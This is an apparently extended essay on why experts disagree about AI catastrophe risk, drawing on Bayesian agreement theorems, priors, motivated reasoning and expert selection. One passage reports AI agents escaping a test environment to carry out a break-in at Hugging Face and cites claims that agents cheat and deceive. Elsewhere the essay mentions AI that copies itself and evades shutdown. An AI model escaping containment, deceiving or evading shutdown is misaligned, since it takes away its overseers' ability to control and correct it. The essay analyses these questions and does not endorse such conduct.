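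On the evidence so far, unequal knowledge of the arguments probably explains a fair amount of the spread in estimates among researchers who have never looked closely at the question, including some who give survey answers near zero. It explains much less of the gap between LeCun and Hinton, or between the groups in the 2023 study. In the discussion under *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement*, one participant gave three reasons why would-be rationalists disagree: incomplete exchange of information, different priors, and different shortcuts or errors in computation. Better communication fixes only the first, and people who have argued for years have already gained most of its benefit.

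## Scarce evidence and the weight of priors

People who still disagree after years of argument may have started from very different priors and not yet seen enough evidence to outweigh the difference. If so, and if both sides weigh new evidence in the same way, their percentages may move a great deal, but the ratio between their odds should stay the same.

### How much evidence agreement would take

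The skeptics and the concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study finished with median credences of 0.12% and 20%. Those are odds of about 1 to 832 and 1 to 4, which differ by a factor of 208. Suppose both sides agree that some new evidence is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Each side then multiplies its odds by ten, which moves the skeptics to about 1.2% and the concerned participants to about 71%. The gap widens from about 20 percentage points to about 70, and the odds still differ by a factor of 208.

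| Agreed likelihood ratio | Skeptics | Concerned | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.012% | 2.4% | 2.4 |
| 1 (no evidence) | 0.12% | 20% | 20 |
| 10 | 1.2% | 71% | 70 |
| 100 | 11% | 96% | 85 |
| 1,000 | 55% | 99.6% | 45 |
| 10,000 | 92% | 99.96% | 8 |

Evidence of danger would bring the two sides within ten percentage points of each other only if it had a likelihood ratio of at least about 7,500. Four independent findings with a ratio of ten each would be enough, but a second escape by the same company's agents from the same kind of test environment would count for much less than the first. Reassuring evidence would close the gap faster, because the skeptics' estimate is already close to zero.

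Even evidence of safety accumulates slowly, though. Suppose both sides think that half of the risk before 2100 comes before 2050. If humanity reaches 2050 unharmed, both should halve their odds, which lowers their estimates to about 11% and 0.06%. Nearly a quarter of a century of safety would be only two-to-one evidence against catastrophe. So a gap of this size could easily outlast the careers of the people now arguing, even if they weighed all the evidence the same way.

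### When shared evidence brings opinions together

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that the opinions of two people with different priors can converge if both see the same unending stream of information. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* contrasts this with Aumann's theorem, in which the two people share a prior but have different information.

Let P and Q be the two people's priors over every possible sequence of observations. After *n* observations, let dₙ be the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event A:

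dₙ = largest value of |P(A | first *n* observations) − Q(A | first *n* observations)|

The theorem's main condition is that any event with zero probability under P also has zero probability under Q. The person with prior Q can then be certain that dₙ will shrink to zero. If the condition also holds in the other direction, both people can be certain of this.

In the lecture's example, one person expects a coin to land heads about 11% of the time and the other expects 89%. After *n* tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by 7/(*n* + 9). The gap is 78 percentage points at the start, 24 after 20 tosses, 6 after 100 and about 1 after 600. Their beliefs about the coin's long-run share of heads converge more slowly. In a simulated run of 600 tosses, dₙ fell only from 0.99 to 0.23, so they still differed by 23 percentage points on some statement about that share.

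Coin tosses are easy to repeat, and each one bears directly on the same question. But a catastrophe from AI can happen only once, and the indirect evidence comes from systems that keep changing. The theorem also puts no limit on how long agreement can take.

Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, argue that the condition on zero probabilities assumes a good deal of initial agreement, which rationality doesn't require. Two people with credences of 1% and 99% can satisfy it, but not if one has a credence of zero and the other one in a million. They prove that under a weaker condition, a person can be certain only that the two will either reach consensus or polarize. Zero probabilities are probably not the main obstacle to agreement on AI risk, since even the lowest forecast in the 2023 study was above zero.

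### When more evidence does not help

Two people can come to predict the same observations and still disagree about what explains them. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, study people who are slightly unsure what a signal means. In one of their examples, inspectors look for a secret nuclear weapons program. Radioactive residue at one site is strong evidence, and residue at three sites is nearly conclusive. But if the inspectors find residue everywhere in the country, they should start to suspect their instruments.

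Suppose that after a very large number of tests, everyone knows that AI agents try to break out of their test environments at some rate *r*. In the model, each person's final odds are then:

final odds = prior odds × f(r | catastrophe coming) / f(r | no catastrophe coming)

Here f is the probability density the person assigned to that rate in advance. All the tests together give a single likelihood ratio, the one for the rate itself. The concerned might consider that rate three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. Skeptics might consider it equally likely either way, because they think it depends on how carefully companies build their test environments. The ratio between the two sides' odds would then rise from 208 to 624, and more tests would not change it.

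Acemoglu and colleagues prove that even vanishingly small uncertainty about the signals can make disagreement last. Each person can be almost certain that they will eventually learn the truth and that the other will not. Whether this happens depends on the probabilities people assign to signal rates they had thought very unlikely. In the paper's leading example, disagreement lasts if those probabilities fall off slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, but not if they fall off fast, as in a normal one. The two people may also come close to agreement for a long time before diverging again, so a period of convergence does not prove that they will end up agreeing.

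Shared evidence can even push people in opposite directions. As Nielsen and Stewart show, this happens exactly when the less confident person's likelihood ratio is below 1 and the more confident person's is above 1. In their example, two polling experts give these chances of winning an election:

| | Party one, candidate 1 | Party one, candidate 2 | Party two, candidate 3 | Party two, candidate 4 |
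|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Second expert | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

The first expert gives party one a 42% chance of winning, and the second gives it 58%. Both then learn that candidates 1 and 3 have won their parties' nominations. The first expert thinks party one has picked its weaker candidate and lowers its chance to 33%. The second thinks it has picked its stronger one and raises its chance to 67%. Both have followed Bayes' rule, and neither held an extreme view at the start. Participants in the 2023 study similarly disagreed about whether explosive economic growth would be a sign of danger or safety.

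### Slow change or a more intelligent species

According to Rosenberg and colleagues, who ran that study, the two groups started from different assumptions about the world. The skeptics tended to think that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid human extinction unlikely. The concerned group reasoned from what has often happened when a more intelligent species arrived, as when humans wiped out large mammals on most continents.

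Each picture relies on a reference class, a set of past cases that someone treats as similar enough to supply a probability. A commenter on the study's online summary listed precedents that favor the skeptics: nobody has built an AI as capable as a person, no technology that could kill everyone has existed, and machines have never run a whole supply chain without people. On this view, the concerned need long theoretical arguments because they are predicting a break with history, while skeptics can point to the record.

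Both reference classes have obvious weaknesses. If a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be here to observe it, so the absence of such a catastrophe is arguably less reassuring than it looks. The comparison with large mammals leaves out that people design and train AI systems, whereas mammoths had no control over what humans were like.

A person who isn't sure which picture applies can give some weight to both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the slow-change picture implies a 0.1% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and the species picture implies 50%. Giving the species picture a weight of 40% produces an estimate of about 20%, while an estimate of 0.12% requires giving it a weight of about one in 2,500. A skeptic could reply that the species picture implies much less than 50%. But if she accepts a figure close to that, her low estimate requires near certainty that she has the right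 reference class, and the historical record can't establish that she does.

### The case against using the probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) conclude in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on any of these probabilities. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar cases, deducing it from a theory, or asking people to trust his judgment.

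Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past frequencies, and their choice of data might shift the estimate by 20%. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these can be used to predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Astronomers can use theory to estimate the risk of a large asteroid impact, extrapolating from the thousands of small impacts they have observed, but no comparable theory of AI exists.

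That leaves judgment, which forecasters usually back with a track record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record could show who is good at estimating very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every true probability, but one of them never gives a figure below ε, which they set at 1%. With a logarithmic scoring rule, the better forecaster's average advantage per question is on the order of ε², while the variance of the scores from luck is about 0.1. The advantage stands out only when the number of questions reaches the order of:

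1/ε⁴ = 100,000,000

With the Brier score, another common rule, the number is on the order of 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

These figures are so high partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would affect both scores equally and cancel out. A similar calculation with the logarithmic rule shows that about 100,000 questions would then be enough, including about 1,000 on events with a probability below 1%. Nobody has such a record for catastrophes either, so the objection still holds, though less strongly.

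Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasts of extinction from AI mostly reflect people's priors, because there is little evidence that could change anyone's mind. They think the state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

In reply, Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, defended probabilities for unique events in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. He argued that stating probabilities lets other people check who has predicted AI progress accurately, and that probabilities can be used alongside scenarios and other kinds of planning. Doom Debates' podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024) accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning. That criticism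 doesn't apply to their argument, which is that these particular probabilities lack support. They say they have no objection in principle to giving unique events a probability.

A reader of their essay made a better objection. If nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't support their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. The reader added that good policies should help whether the risk is high or negligible. But a long halt to AI development might be justified at 20% and not at 0.01%, so a government deciding whether to impose one is acting on a rough probability, even if it never states a number. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. That principle is about how governments should act, and it isn't a reason to think the risk is small. Their argument that the risk can't be estimated,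 if it succeeds, counts against a confident 0.12% as much as against a confident 20%.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reported a break-in. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and carried it out, according to The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*. Experts on both sides had wanted real-world evidence, and they now had the same incident to interpret.

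Bengio called the break-in a "wake-up call". He said controlled tests had shown for months that AI agents would cheat and deceive to reach unintended goals. An expert quoted in CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* thought the break-in showed that what happens inside the leading AI companies now affects everyone outside them.

Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, replied to Bengio that the incident was evidence about the developer's safeguards, "not about an emergent will by the software". LeCun similarly blamed badly designed test environments. Magyar Nemzet's *Lehull a lepel* (2026) reports that the security researcher Richard Barnes compared the break-in to the arrival of automated bug-finding software about ten years earlier. Companies used that software on their own systems and eventually prevented most attacks. Barnes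 expects AI-driven hacking to lead to stronger defenses in the same way.

By October the journalist Eoin Higgins was arguing that the news had seemed like it "could end the debate with skeptics", but that OpenAI had simply failed to restrict its agents properly. He blames the panic on observers who accept the AI industry's own stories about how powerful its products are (*Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, 2026). Suen (2025), in *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation*, shows that when Bayesians are uncertain and disagree about the bias in public information, they can go on disagreeing, and even polarize, however much of it they receive.

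None of these commentators gave a probability of catastrophe both before and after the break-in. LeCun seemed as unworried this October as in 2025. Hubinger and Hinton gave figures in September, but neither said the incident had changed his estimate. No shift is visible in either camp, although small ones could have gone unrecorded.

That doesn't show that anyone ignored the evidence. As with the cruxes in the 2023 study, an event E can raise a person's credence in catastrophe, H, only so far if that person expected it:

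P(H | E) ≤ P(H) / P(E)

Someone with a 20% credence in catastrophe who thought such a break-in 90% likely can rise to at most 22% after one occurs. A skeptic at 0.12% who thought it only 10% likely could rise to 1.2%, but only if she were certain that such a break-in would precede a catastrophe. If she thinks leaky test environments produce break-ins whether or not AI is dangerous, her credence should hardly change. Bengio may have had little reason to change his mind because he expected something like it, and LeCun may have had little reason to because he thinks carelessness explains it.

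We don't know what each of them would have predicted in June. Dorst points out in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that standard Bayesian models can explain persistent disagreement but not beliefs that change in a predictable direction. If a skeptic had known in June that the next incident would reassure him whatever it was, he should have become less worried then. Likewise, a worried researcher who knew that any incident would alarm her should already have become more worried.

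### Whether a prior can be an accident

Even if experts disagree because they have different priors, their disagreement may not be justified. In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, Hanson (2006) asks how people should regard a prior once they consider where it came from. In a later blog post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, he gives the extreme case of a person who learns that someone has just put a probe into her brain and randomly changed her prior. She would probably want to undo the change. Hanson thinks genes and upbringing raise the same problem, because they also shape people's attitudes partly by chance.

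To state this formally, Hanson introduces a pre-prior, *q*, which describes what a person would believe before finding out which prior she and everyone else will have. He requires *q* to match her actual prior once she finds out. Suppose there are two possible priors, P and P′, and E is the event that AI causes a catastrophe. Then:

q(E | I have P and you have P′) = P(E)

q(E | I have P′ and you have P) = P′(E)

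If she thinks the chance of a catastrophe would be the same had nature swapped their priors, the left-hand sides are equal, so P(E) must equal P′(E). Anyone who keeps a different prior must therefore believe that its origin tied it to the truth in a way that the origins of other people's priors did not. Hanson's example is two astronomers with the same data who disagree about whether the universe is infinite. Neither can justify a different prior by appealing to ordinary genetic inheritance, because genes don't vary with the size of the universe.

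Temperament may contribute to the split over AI. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that the skeptics were more likely to meet deadlines and spent more time on each question, and some early reviewers guessed that the concerned were more open to new experiences. If openness makes people worry about AI, Hanson's argument applies directly, because people are not born more open in worlds where AI is dangerous. Training is harder to classify, because it may have taught a researcher facts about AI, which are information she can share, or only given her a habit of trusting long theoretical arguments, which would be an accident of the kind Hanson describes.

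The LessWrong post *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* sets out the main replies. Wei Dai imagines a programmer who tosses a coin to decide whether a robot will believe that coins land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. To satisfy Hanson's condition, the robot would have to treat that toss as evidence about how other coins land, which seems absurd. Dai also complains that Hanson doesn't explain how someone who fails the condition should correct herself. Hanson answers that a rule can be sound even if it doesn't include a procedure for how to meet it from every starting point.

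A subjective Bayesian, who thinks rationality requires consistent credences but not one particular prior, can reject the condition altogether. The post attributes a similar view to Yudkowsky. Every justification has to stop somewhere, so discovering that a bias helped form a prior is not by itself a reason to give it up. People also have to use their existing priors to judge whether a temperament is misleading.

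This reply lets a researcher keep her credence, but it equally lets people with different priors keep theirs, so she can't expect them to adopt hers. Hanson's argument is more demanding, but it still doesn't settle which credence two people who disagree should converge on. The midpoint between 0.12% and 20% is about 10% if they average the percentages, but about 1.7% if they average the logarithms of their odds.

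### Priors or disputed likelihoods

Priors in Aumann's sense include likelihood ratios as well as starting credences. The scarce-evidence explanation requires people to have different starting credences but the same likelihood ratios, but the likelihood ratios differed in the 2023 study. By the participants' forecasts, a finding that AI systems can copy themselves and evade shutdown had a likelihood ratio of about ten for the median skeptic and about one for the median concerned participant. The finding would therefore have reduced the ratio between the two groups' odds about tenfold instead of leaving it unchanged.

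Both groups also gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. If only AI that capable could cause an existential catastrophe, their final medians imply that the chance of one, given such AI, is about 0.13% for the skeptics and 23% for the concerned. Almost all of the gap therefore comes from what they expect such AI to do and how they expect people to respond.

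Much of what looks like a difference in starting credences is therefore probably a dispute over likelihoods. But with so few comparable cases, those likelihoods come largely from the same pictures of slow change or displacement by a more intelligent species, so in that wider sense priors do dominate the estimates.

The distinction still matters for research, because people can investigate a disputed likelihood. If LeCun is right that leaky test environments explain the break-in, agents in well-built environments should seldom try to get out. Outside evaluators could test this. If both sides wrote down beforehand how likely they thought each result was, they would find it harder to explain away the outcome.

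## Motivated reasoning and the selection of experts

People explain away unwelcome results more readily when they have a stake in the answer, and many AI researchers have built careers, companies or friendships around one view of the technology. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study barely changed their forecasts. The institute suggested that "non-epistemic factors" may partly drive beliefs about AI risk, and pointed to psychologists' work on motivated reasoning.

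### How a small bias could open a large gap

Motivated reasoning is judging evidence in a way that favors the conclusion one wants to reach. A motivated reasoner looks hard for flaws in unwelcome evidence but accepts welcome evidence with little scrutiny. Unlike a liar, she holds the credence she reports.

Suppose a concerned researcher and a skeptic start with the same credence in AI catastrophe and see two equally strong findings, one alarming and one reassuring, with likelihood ratios of 4 and 1/4. An unbiased person would end where she began, since 4 × 1/4 = 1. But suppose each of them counts the unwelcome finding for less than it is worth:

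| | Alarming finding | Reassuring finding | Combined effect on odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Concerned | 4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Skeptic | 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Their odds now differ by a factor of four. After four such pairs of findings, they would differ by a factor of 256, more than the factor of 208 between the two groups at the end of the 2023 study. So a modest bias could in principle produce a gap that large between people who began in agreement.

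### The charge against the skeptics

Critics say that skeptics of AI risk are biased because they make money from building AI, or would rather not think that their life's work could kill people. If money were the main cause of skepticism, researchers in companies should give lower estimates of the risk than researchers in universities. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 5% in both groups, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Industry researchers gave a slightly higher probability than academics to extremely good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (12.75% versus 10%), but both groups gave 5% to extremely bad outcomes.

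Field found weak evidence of the predicted difference. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), industry respondents rated the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated at 3.57 on average, and academics rated it at 3.27. But the industry averages in his survey are all multiples of one-fourteenth, which suggests that there were only about fourteen industry respondents, so the difference could easily be chance. Industry respondents were less inclined than academics to say that anyone can always turn off a misbehaving AI, or that safety work wastes time.

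Interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025 point the other way. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that those at the leading AI companies took the idea that AI could soon automate AI research more seriously than the academics did, and said their employers encouraged them to discuss it. The companies may still be biased, because talk of explosive progress can also attract investors, as some interviewees pointed out. Critics could also have alleged bias if the company researchers had dismissed the idea, by saying that they were protecting their products.

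Academics have incentives too. One PhD student told Field and colleagues that raising the subject at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company scientist said that academics worry about losing funding over it. A professor described skepticism as part of academic culture. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to an interview, and ten of those 25 came through recommendations or professional connections. The interviews are good evidence that such pressures exist, but we can't tell from them how much the pressures affect anyone's credence.

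The other version of the charge is that researchers prefer to think their work is harmless. If so, they should be more optimistic about AI than the public, and they are. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 survey of 4,260 AI researchers, of whom 9% thought AI's risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% in a survey of the British public. But this gap may also arise because people who like a technology are more likely to go into it, or because researchers know something that the public doesn't. The question also covered every kind of risk, so the answers are weak evidence of what either group thinks about extinction.

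O'Donovan and colleagues recommend skepticism toward anyone who assesses a technology in which they have a political or financial stake. Applied evenly, this rule would require skepticism toward most of the people who build the leading AI systems and most of those who study how these systems could fail.

### The charge against the concerned

Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, attributes the AI field's bold predictions partly to people's worldviews and partly to opportunism. Critics who apply this explanation to people worried about AI catastrophe usually point to funding, status or regulation as the motive.

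The Point's *Dispatches from the present* notes that Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, was one of the most generous funders of research on AI risk. The essay expresses distrust of people who are easily impressed by wealth, and of Yudkowsky for having written a bad Harry Potter novel. Neither the money nor the novel bears on whether AI is dangerous. If grants explained the worry, it should be rare among researchers who don't depend on them. But in the 2023 AI Impacts survey of researchers who had published at general AI venues, a majority of respondents gave extinction or a similar outcome at least a 5% chance.

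Funding may have more influence on which questions researchers ask. Open Philanthropy funded both that survey and the Forecasting Research Institute's study. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the survey treated researchers as forecasters and asked them for a probability of extinction, which left no room for other ways of describing their concerns. When O'Donovan's team asked researchers an open question about what worried them most, 3% named existential risk and 4% gave answers about alignment and control. In the institute's study, however, the skeptics ended almost as skeptical as they began, so the foundation's funding did not secure a result in its favor.

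A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary argued that AI safety researchers may be among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas superforecasters have little to lose by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%. If status biases the groups in this way, the concerned should resist lowering their estimates more than the skeptics resist raising theirs. In the study, however, the concerned group's median odds fell by a quarter, while the skeptics' rose by about a fifth. The concerned were at least as willing to move, although little of that movement seems to have come from the debate. They also have a strong motive to hope that they are wrong, since they presumably want to survive.

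The charge about regulation is that warnings help large companies by inviting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to meet. If so, the companies should favor rules that hurt competitors more than themselves, and some of Anthropic's positions fit. The blogger Simon Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign a recent open letter on open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Amodei instead called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A crackdown would protect Anthropic's products, but a company that sincerely feared misuse might ask for the same thing. Anthropic also says it has never advocated a ban on open-weights models.

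The timing counts against the simplest form of this charge, because the founders of the leading AI companies were worried before they had a market position to defend. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes that reducing large-scale risks from AI was an important motive for the founders of all three. Motivated reasoning might instead lead a founder to conclude that the danger is real but his own company should build the technology.

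### Who becomes a safety researcher

Two groups of experts can hold very different views even if nobody in either group is biased. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 AI researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 30% and the other 900 put it at 2%. Half of the worried researchers go into safety research, and so do nine of the other 900. The safety field's average estimate is then about 26% and everyone else's is about 3.5%, although no one has changed their mind.

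The available figures fit this kind of sorting. Safety researchers in Field's survey averaged 1.57 on the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, less than half the average in either of the other groups, though very few of them answered. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median answer was 9% among respondents who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little about it. In discussing a similar comparison, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* acknowledges that people may think about the subject more because they are already concerned.

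The paper also reports that 71% of those who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. That figure contradicts another table in the paper, where the group's median for such outcomes is 5%, so it should not be used as evidence that thinking about the risk makes people worry.

An audience that chooses to attend an event on the subject can differ even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, before a public event at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of existential risk from AI was in the range of 40% to 60%. AI researchers had given 5% to almost the same question two years earlier. Changes to the wording and two years of AI progress may explain part of the difference, but self-selection probably explains a large part.

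Selection also affects the rest of the field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. Interviewees told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave universities for the leading companies. Expecting AI to become very powerful may make someone more hopeful, more frightened or both, so this sorting doesn't push risk estimates in one clear direction. People who think AI is too dangerous to build may stay out of the field, which would leave the remaining experts less worried on average.

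Selection can't be the origin of the disagreement, because people have to disagree before they can sort themselves into groups by opinion. But it reduces how much an outsider can learn from each group's views. A high average risk estimate among safety researchers is roughly what one would expect whether the danger is large or small.

### Speaking against one's interest

People are less likely to be seeking gain when they make a statement against their own interests. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatures, including those of Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Their signatures are hard to reconcile with the idea that people who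 profit from AI can't bring themselves to see a danger in it.

But they may have risked little by signing. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that pacing development is "in everyone's interest", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. A company that slowed down alone would fall behind, but if every company had to slow down, the current leaders could stay ahead. Still, 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous in a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier* on the day of publication. Signing also doesn't commit anyone to a high estimate of catastrophe risk, since a person can want the ability to slow development without expecting to need it.

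A 2024 letter is a better example of people speaking against their interest, because the signatories criticized their current or former employers. They objected that confidentiality agreements kept staff from voicing concerns about risk. The Hill reported that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the letter, six of them anonymously. The two letters were written two years apart and had different demands, but the contrast between 13 signatures and more than 1,200 suggests that employers' approval affects what their staff will say in public.

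Resignations such as Hinton's from Google and Coxon's from Anthropic cost more. They are good evidence of sincerity, which is only part of what a listener needs. In the earlier example of a laboratory head's warning, a sincere warning had a likelihood ratio of 4, but a listener who thought it equally likely to be marketing gave it only 1.5. If a costly resignation makes her 95% sure that the speaker is sincere, the ratio becomes:

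(0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 1) / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 1) = 0.81 / 0.24 ≈ 3.4

A skeptic at 1% would then move to about 3.3%, instead of 1.5%. No sacrifice can raise the ratio above 4, because that is the ratio for a sincere opinion in this example. People have given up careers, and sometimes their lives, for religions that contradict one another, so the size of a sacrifice shows only how firmly someone believes.

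The public also hears about employees who resign out of fear, but not about those who gradually stop worrying and stay. Among thousands of employees, a few will probably be frightened enough to leave whether or not the fear is justified. To weigh a resignation properly, an outsider would need to know how many colleagues had the same information and were not alarmed by it.

### How many opinions a thousand signatures represent

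Agreement among many experts is strong evidence only if they reached their views separately. The skeptic who heard the same claim from three researchers with independent errors had reason to raise her estimate from 1% to about 49%. If only the first researcher had checked the claim and the other two had trusted him, their agreement would have added nothing, and her estimate should have stayed at the 4.4% she reached after hearing from one.

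Most real cases fall somewhere between these two. Let ρ be the correlation between any two experts' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If each expert's error has variance σ², the variance of the average of *n* estimates is:

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The average of *m* independent experts has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the group is worth:

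m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

| Correlation between errors | 10 experts are worth | 100 experts are worth | 1,000 experts are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The equivalent number of independent opinions, *m*, never exceeds 1/ρ, however many experts there are. With a correlation (ρ) of 0.2, the signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" would be equivalent to about five independent opinions.

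Nobody knows how strongly people's errors about AI catastrophe are correlated. The spread of their answers doesn't reveal it, because a shared mistake moves all the answers together. But the correlation is probably well above zero within each camp. People interviewed by Field et al. said that their colleagues at similar institutions tend to think alike. In the 2023 study, the concerned participants came through Open Philanthropy's staff and the effective altruism community, and all the skeptics had taken part in the same earlier tournament.

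An expert's view on AI catastrophe deserves extra weight when it differs from the views of the people around her, because she is less likely to be repeating what her colleagues think. This applies both to a worried professor whose department would mock her concern and to an unworried researcher on a safety team.

### Telling the explanations apart

Motivated reasoning probably widens the gap between the camps, but the group comparisons give little reason to think it created the gap. Company researchers are not clearly less worried than academics, and the concerned participants in the 2023 study did not stubbornly hold to their estimates. These comparisons use averages, however, so they don't rule out bias in any individual.

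The hardest task is to separate motivated reasoning from differing priors, since either could explain why people argue for months without changing their minds. A change of colleagues would be a better test. If a researcher moves from a university to a safety team and learns nothing new about AI, her credence should stay the same if it reflects a stable prior, but shift toward her new colleagues' views if she wants to fit in. In practice she would also hear their arguments, so someone would have to record her credence and her reasons before and after the move. The surveys and interviews compare different people at one time, so they can't show how such a move affects a person's credence.

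| | Unshared models predict | Differing priors predict | Motivated reasoning predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long debate | Credences converge as people explain their models | Credences hardly move once both sides know the evidence | Credences hardly move, and each side finds fault with unwelcome arguments | Credences hardly moved in the 2023 study, although each side could list the other's best arguments. This favors the second and third explanations |
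| New evidence | Opponents come to agree on what it means after discussing it | The ratio between the two sides' odds stays the same if they agree on likelihood ratios | Each side gives welcome evidence more weight, so their odds move apart | Each side interpreted the Hugging Face break-in to suit its earlier view. Motivated reasoning would explain this, but so would prior disagreement about likelihoods |
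| Change of peer group | Credences move toward new colleagues' views as people learn what those colleagues know | Credences hardly move | Credences move toward new colleagues' views even without new information | Largely untested. LeCun was as unworried after leaving Meta as before, which fits a stable prior but is only one case |

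## What disagreement still requires when the conditions fail

Knowing that she and her opponents don't meet Aumann's conditions doesn't justify a researcher in ignoring their estimates. If the conditions fail only slightly, only a small disagreement is justified.

### When the conditions almost hold

People are rarely certain what someone else's credence is. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, replaced this certainty with a probability *p*. A fact is common *p*-belief when everyone thinks it has a probability of at least *p*, everyone thinks there is a probability of at least *p* that everyone thinks this, and so on without end. They proved that if two people share a prior and their posteriors are common *p*-belief, the posteriors differ by at most 2(1 − *p*). Neeman (1996), in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*,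 lowered this limit to 1 − *p* and gave an example in which the posteriors differ by exactly that amount.

A 20-point gap is therefore possible only if *p* is at most 0.80. The older limit would have allowed *p* to be as high as 0.90. With *p* at 0.80, Neeman's example has three states with prior probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Suppose a catastrophe happens only in state 3. A skeptic can't tell state 1 from state 2, and a concerned researcher can't tell state 2 from state 3. If the true state is 2, the skeptic's credence in catastrophe is 0% and the researcher's is 20%. Each gives an 80% chance to state 2, the only state in which they hold this pair of credences.

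The gap would disappear as soon as they talked. If he announced 0%, she would know the state was not 3, and her credence would drop to 0% too. So people who have told each other their credences can stay 20 points apart only if considerable doubt remains, for example about whether the other person was sincere.

Nobody knows a colleague's exact credence, but the theorem also works with ranges. Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026) prove in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* that if two people with a common prior have common knowledge of a range for each posterior, the ranges must overlap. Two such people could not have common knowledge that one puts the risk of AI catastrophe below 1% and the other puts it above 10%.

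If they know the ranges only approximately, the nearest points of the two ranges can be at most this far apart:

(2δ + ε) / (1 + δ)

Here δ measures how far each person is from being able to tell whether the situation they seem to share has arisen, and ε is the chance that the ranges are wrong when it has. If both are 2%, the limit is about 6 points, which still rules out the 9-point gap between 1% and 10%. If both are 5%, the limit is about 14 points, which would allow that gap.

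All of these results assume a common prior. Hellman drops that assumption in *Almost Common Priors*. He considers all the priors that could have produced the credences each person would hold in every state, and picks the closest pair, one for each person. The prior distance is the most that these two priors differ on the probability of any event, and commonly known posteriors can't differ by more than that. In one of his examples, two people start from different priors, but a single shared prior could also have produced their later credences. Their prior distance is therefore zero, so if their posteriors are common knowledge, they must be equal, as in Aumann's theorem.

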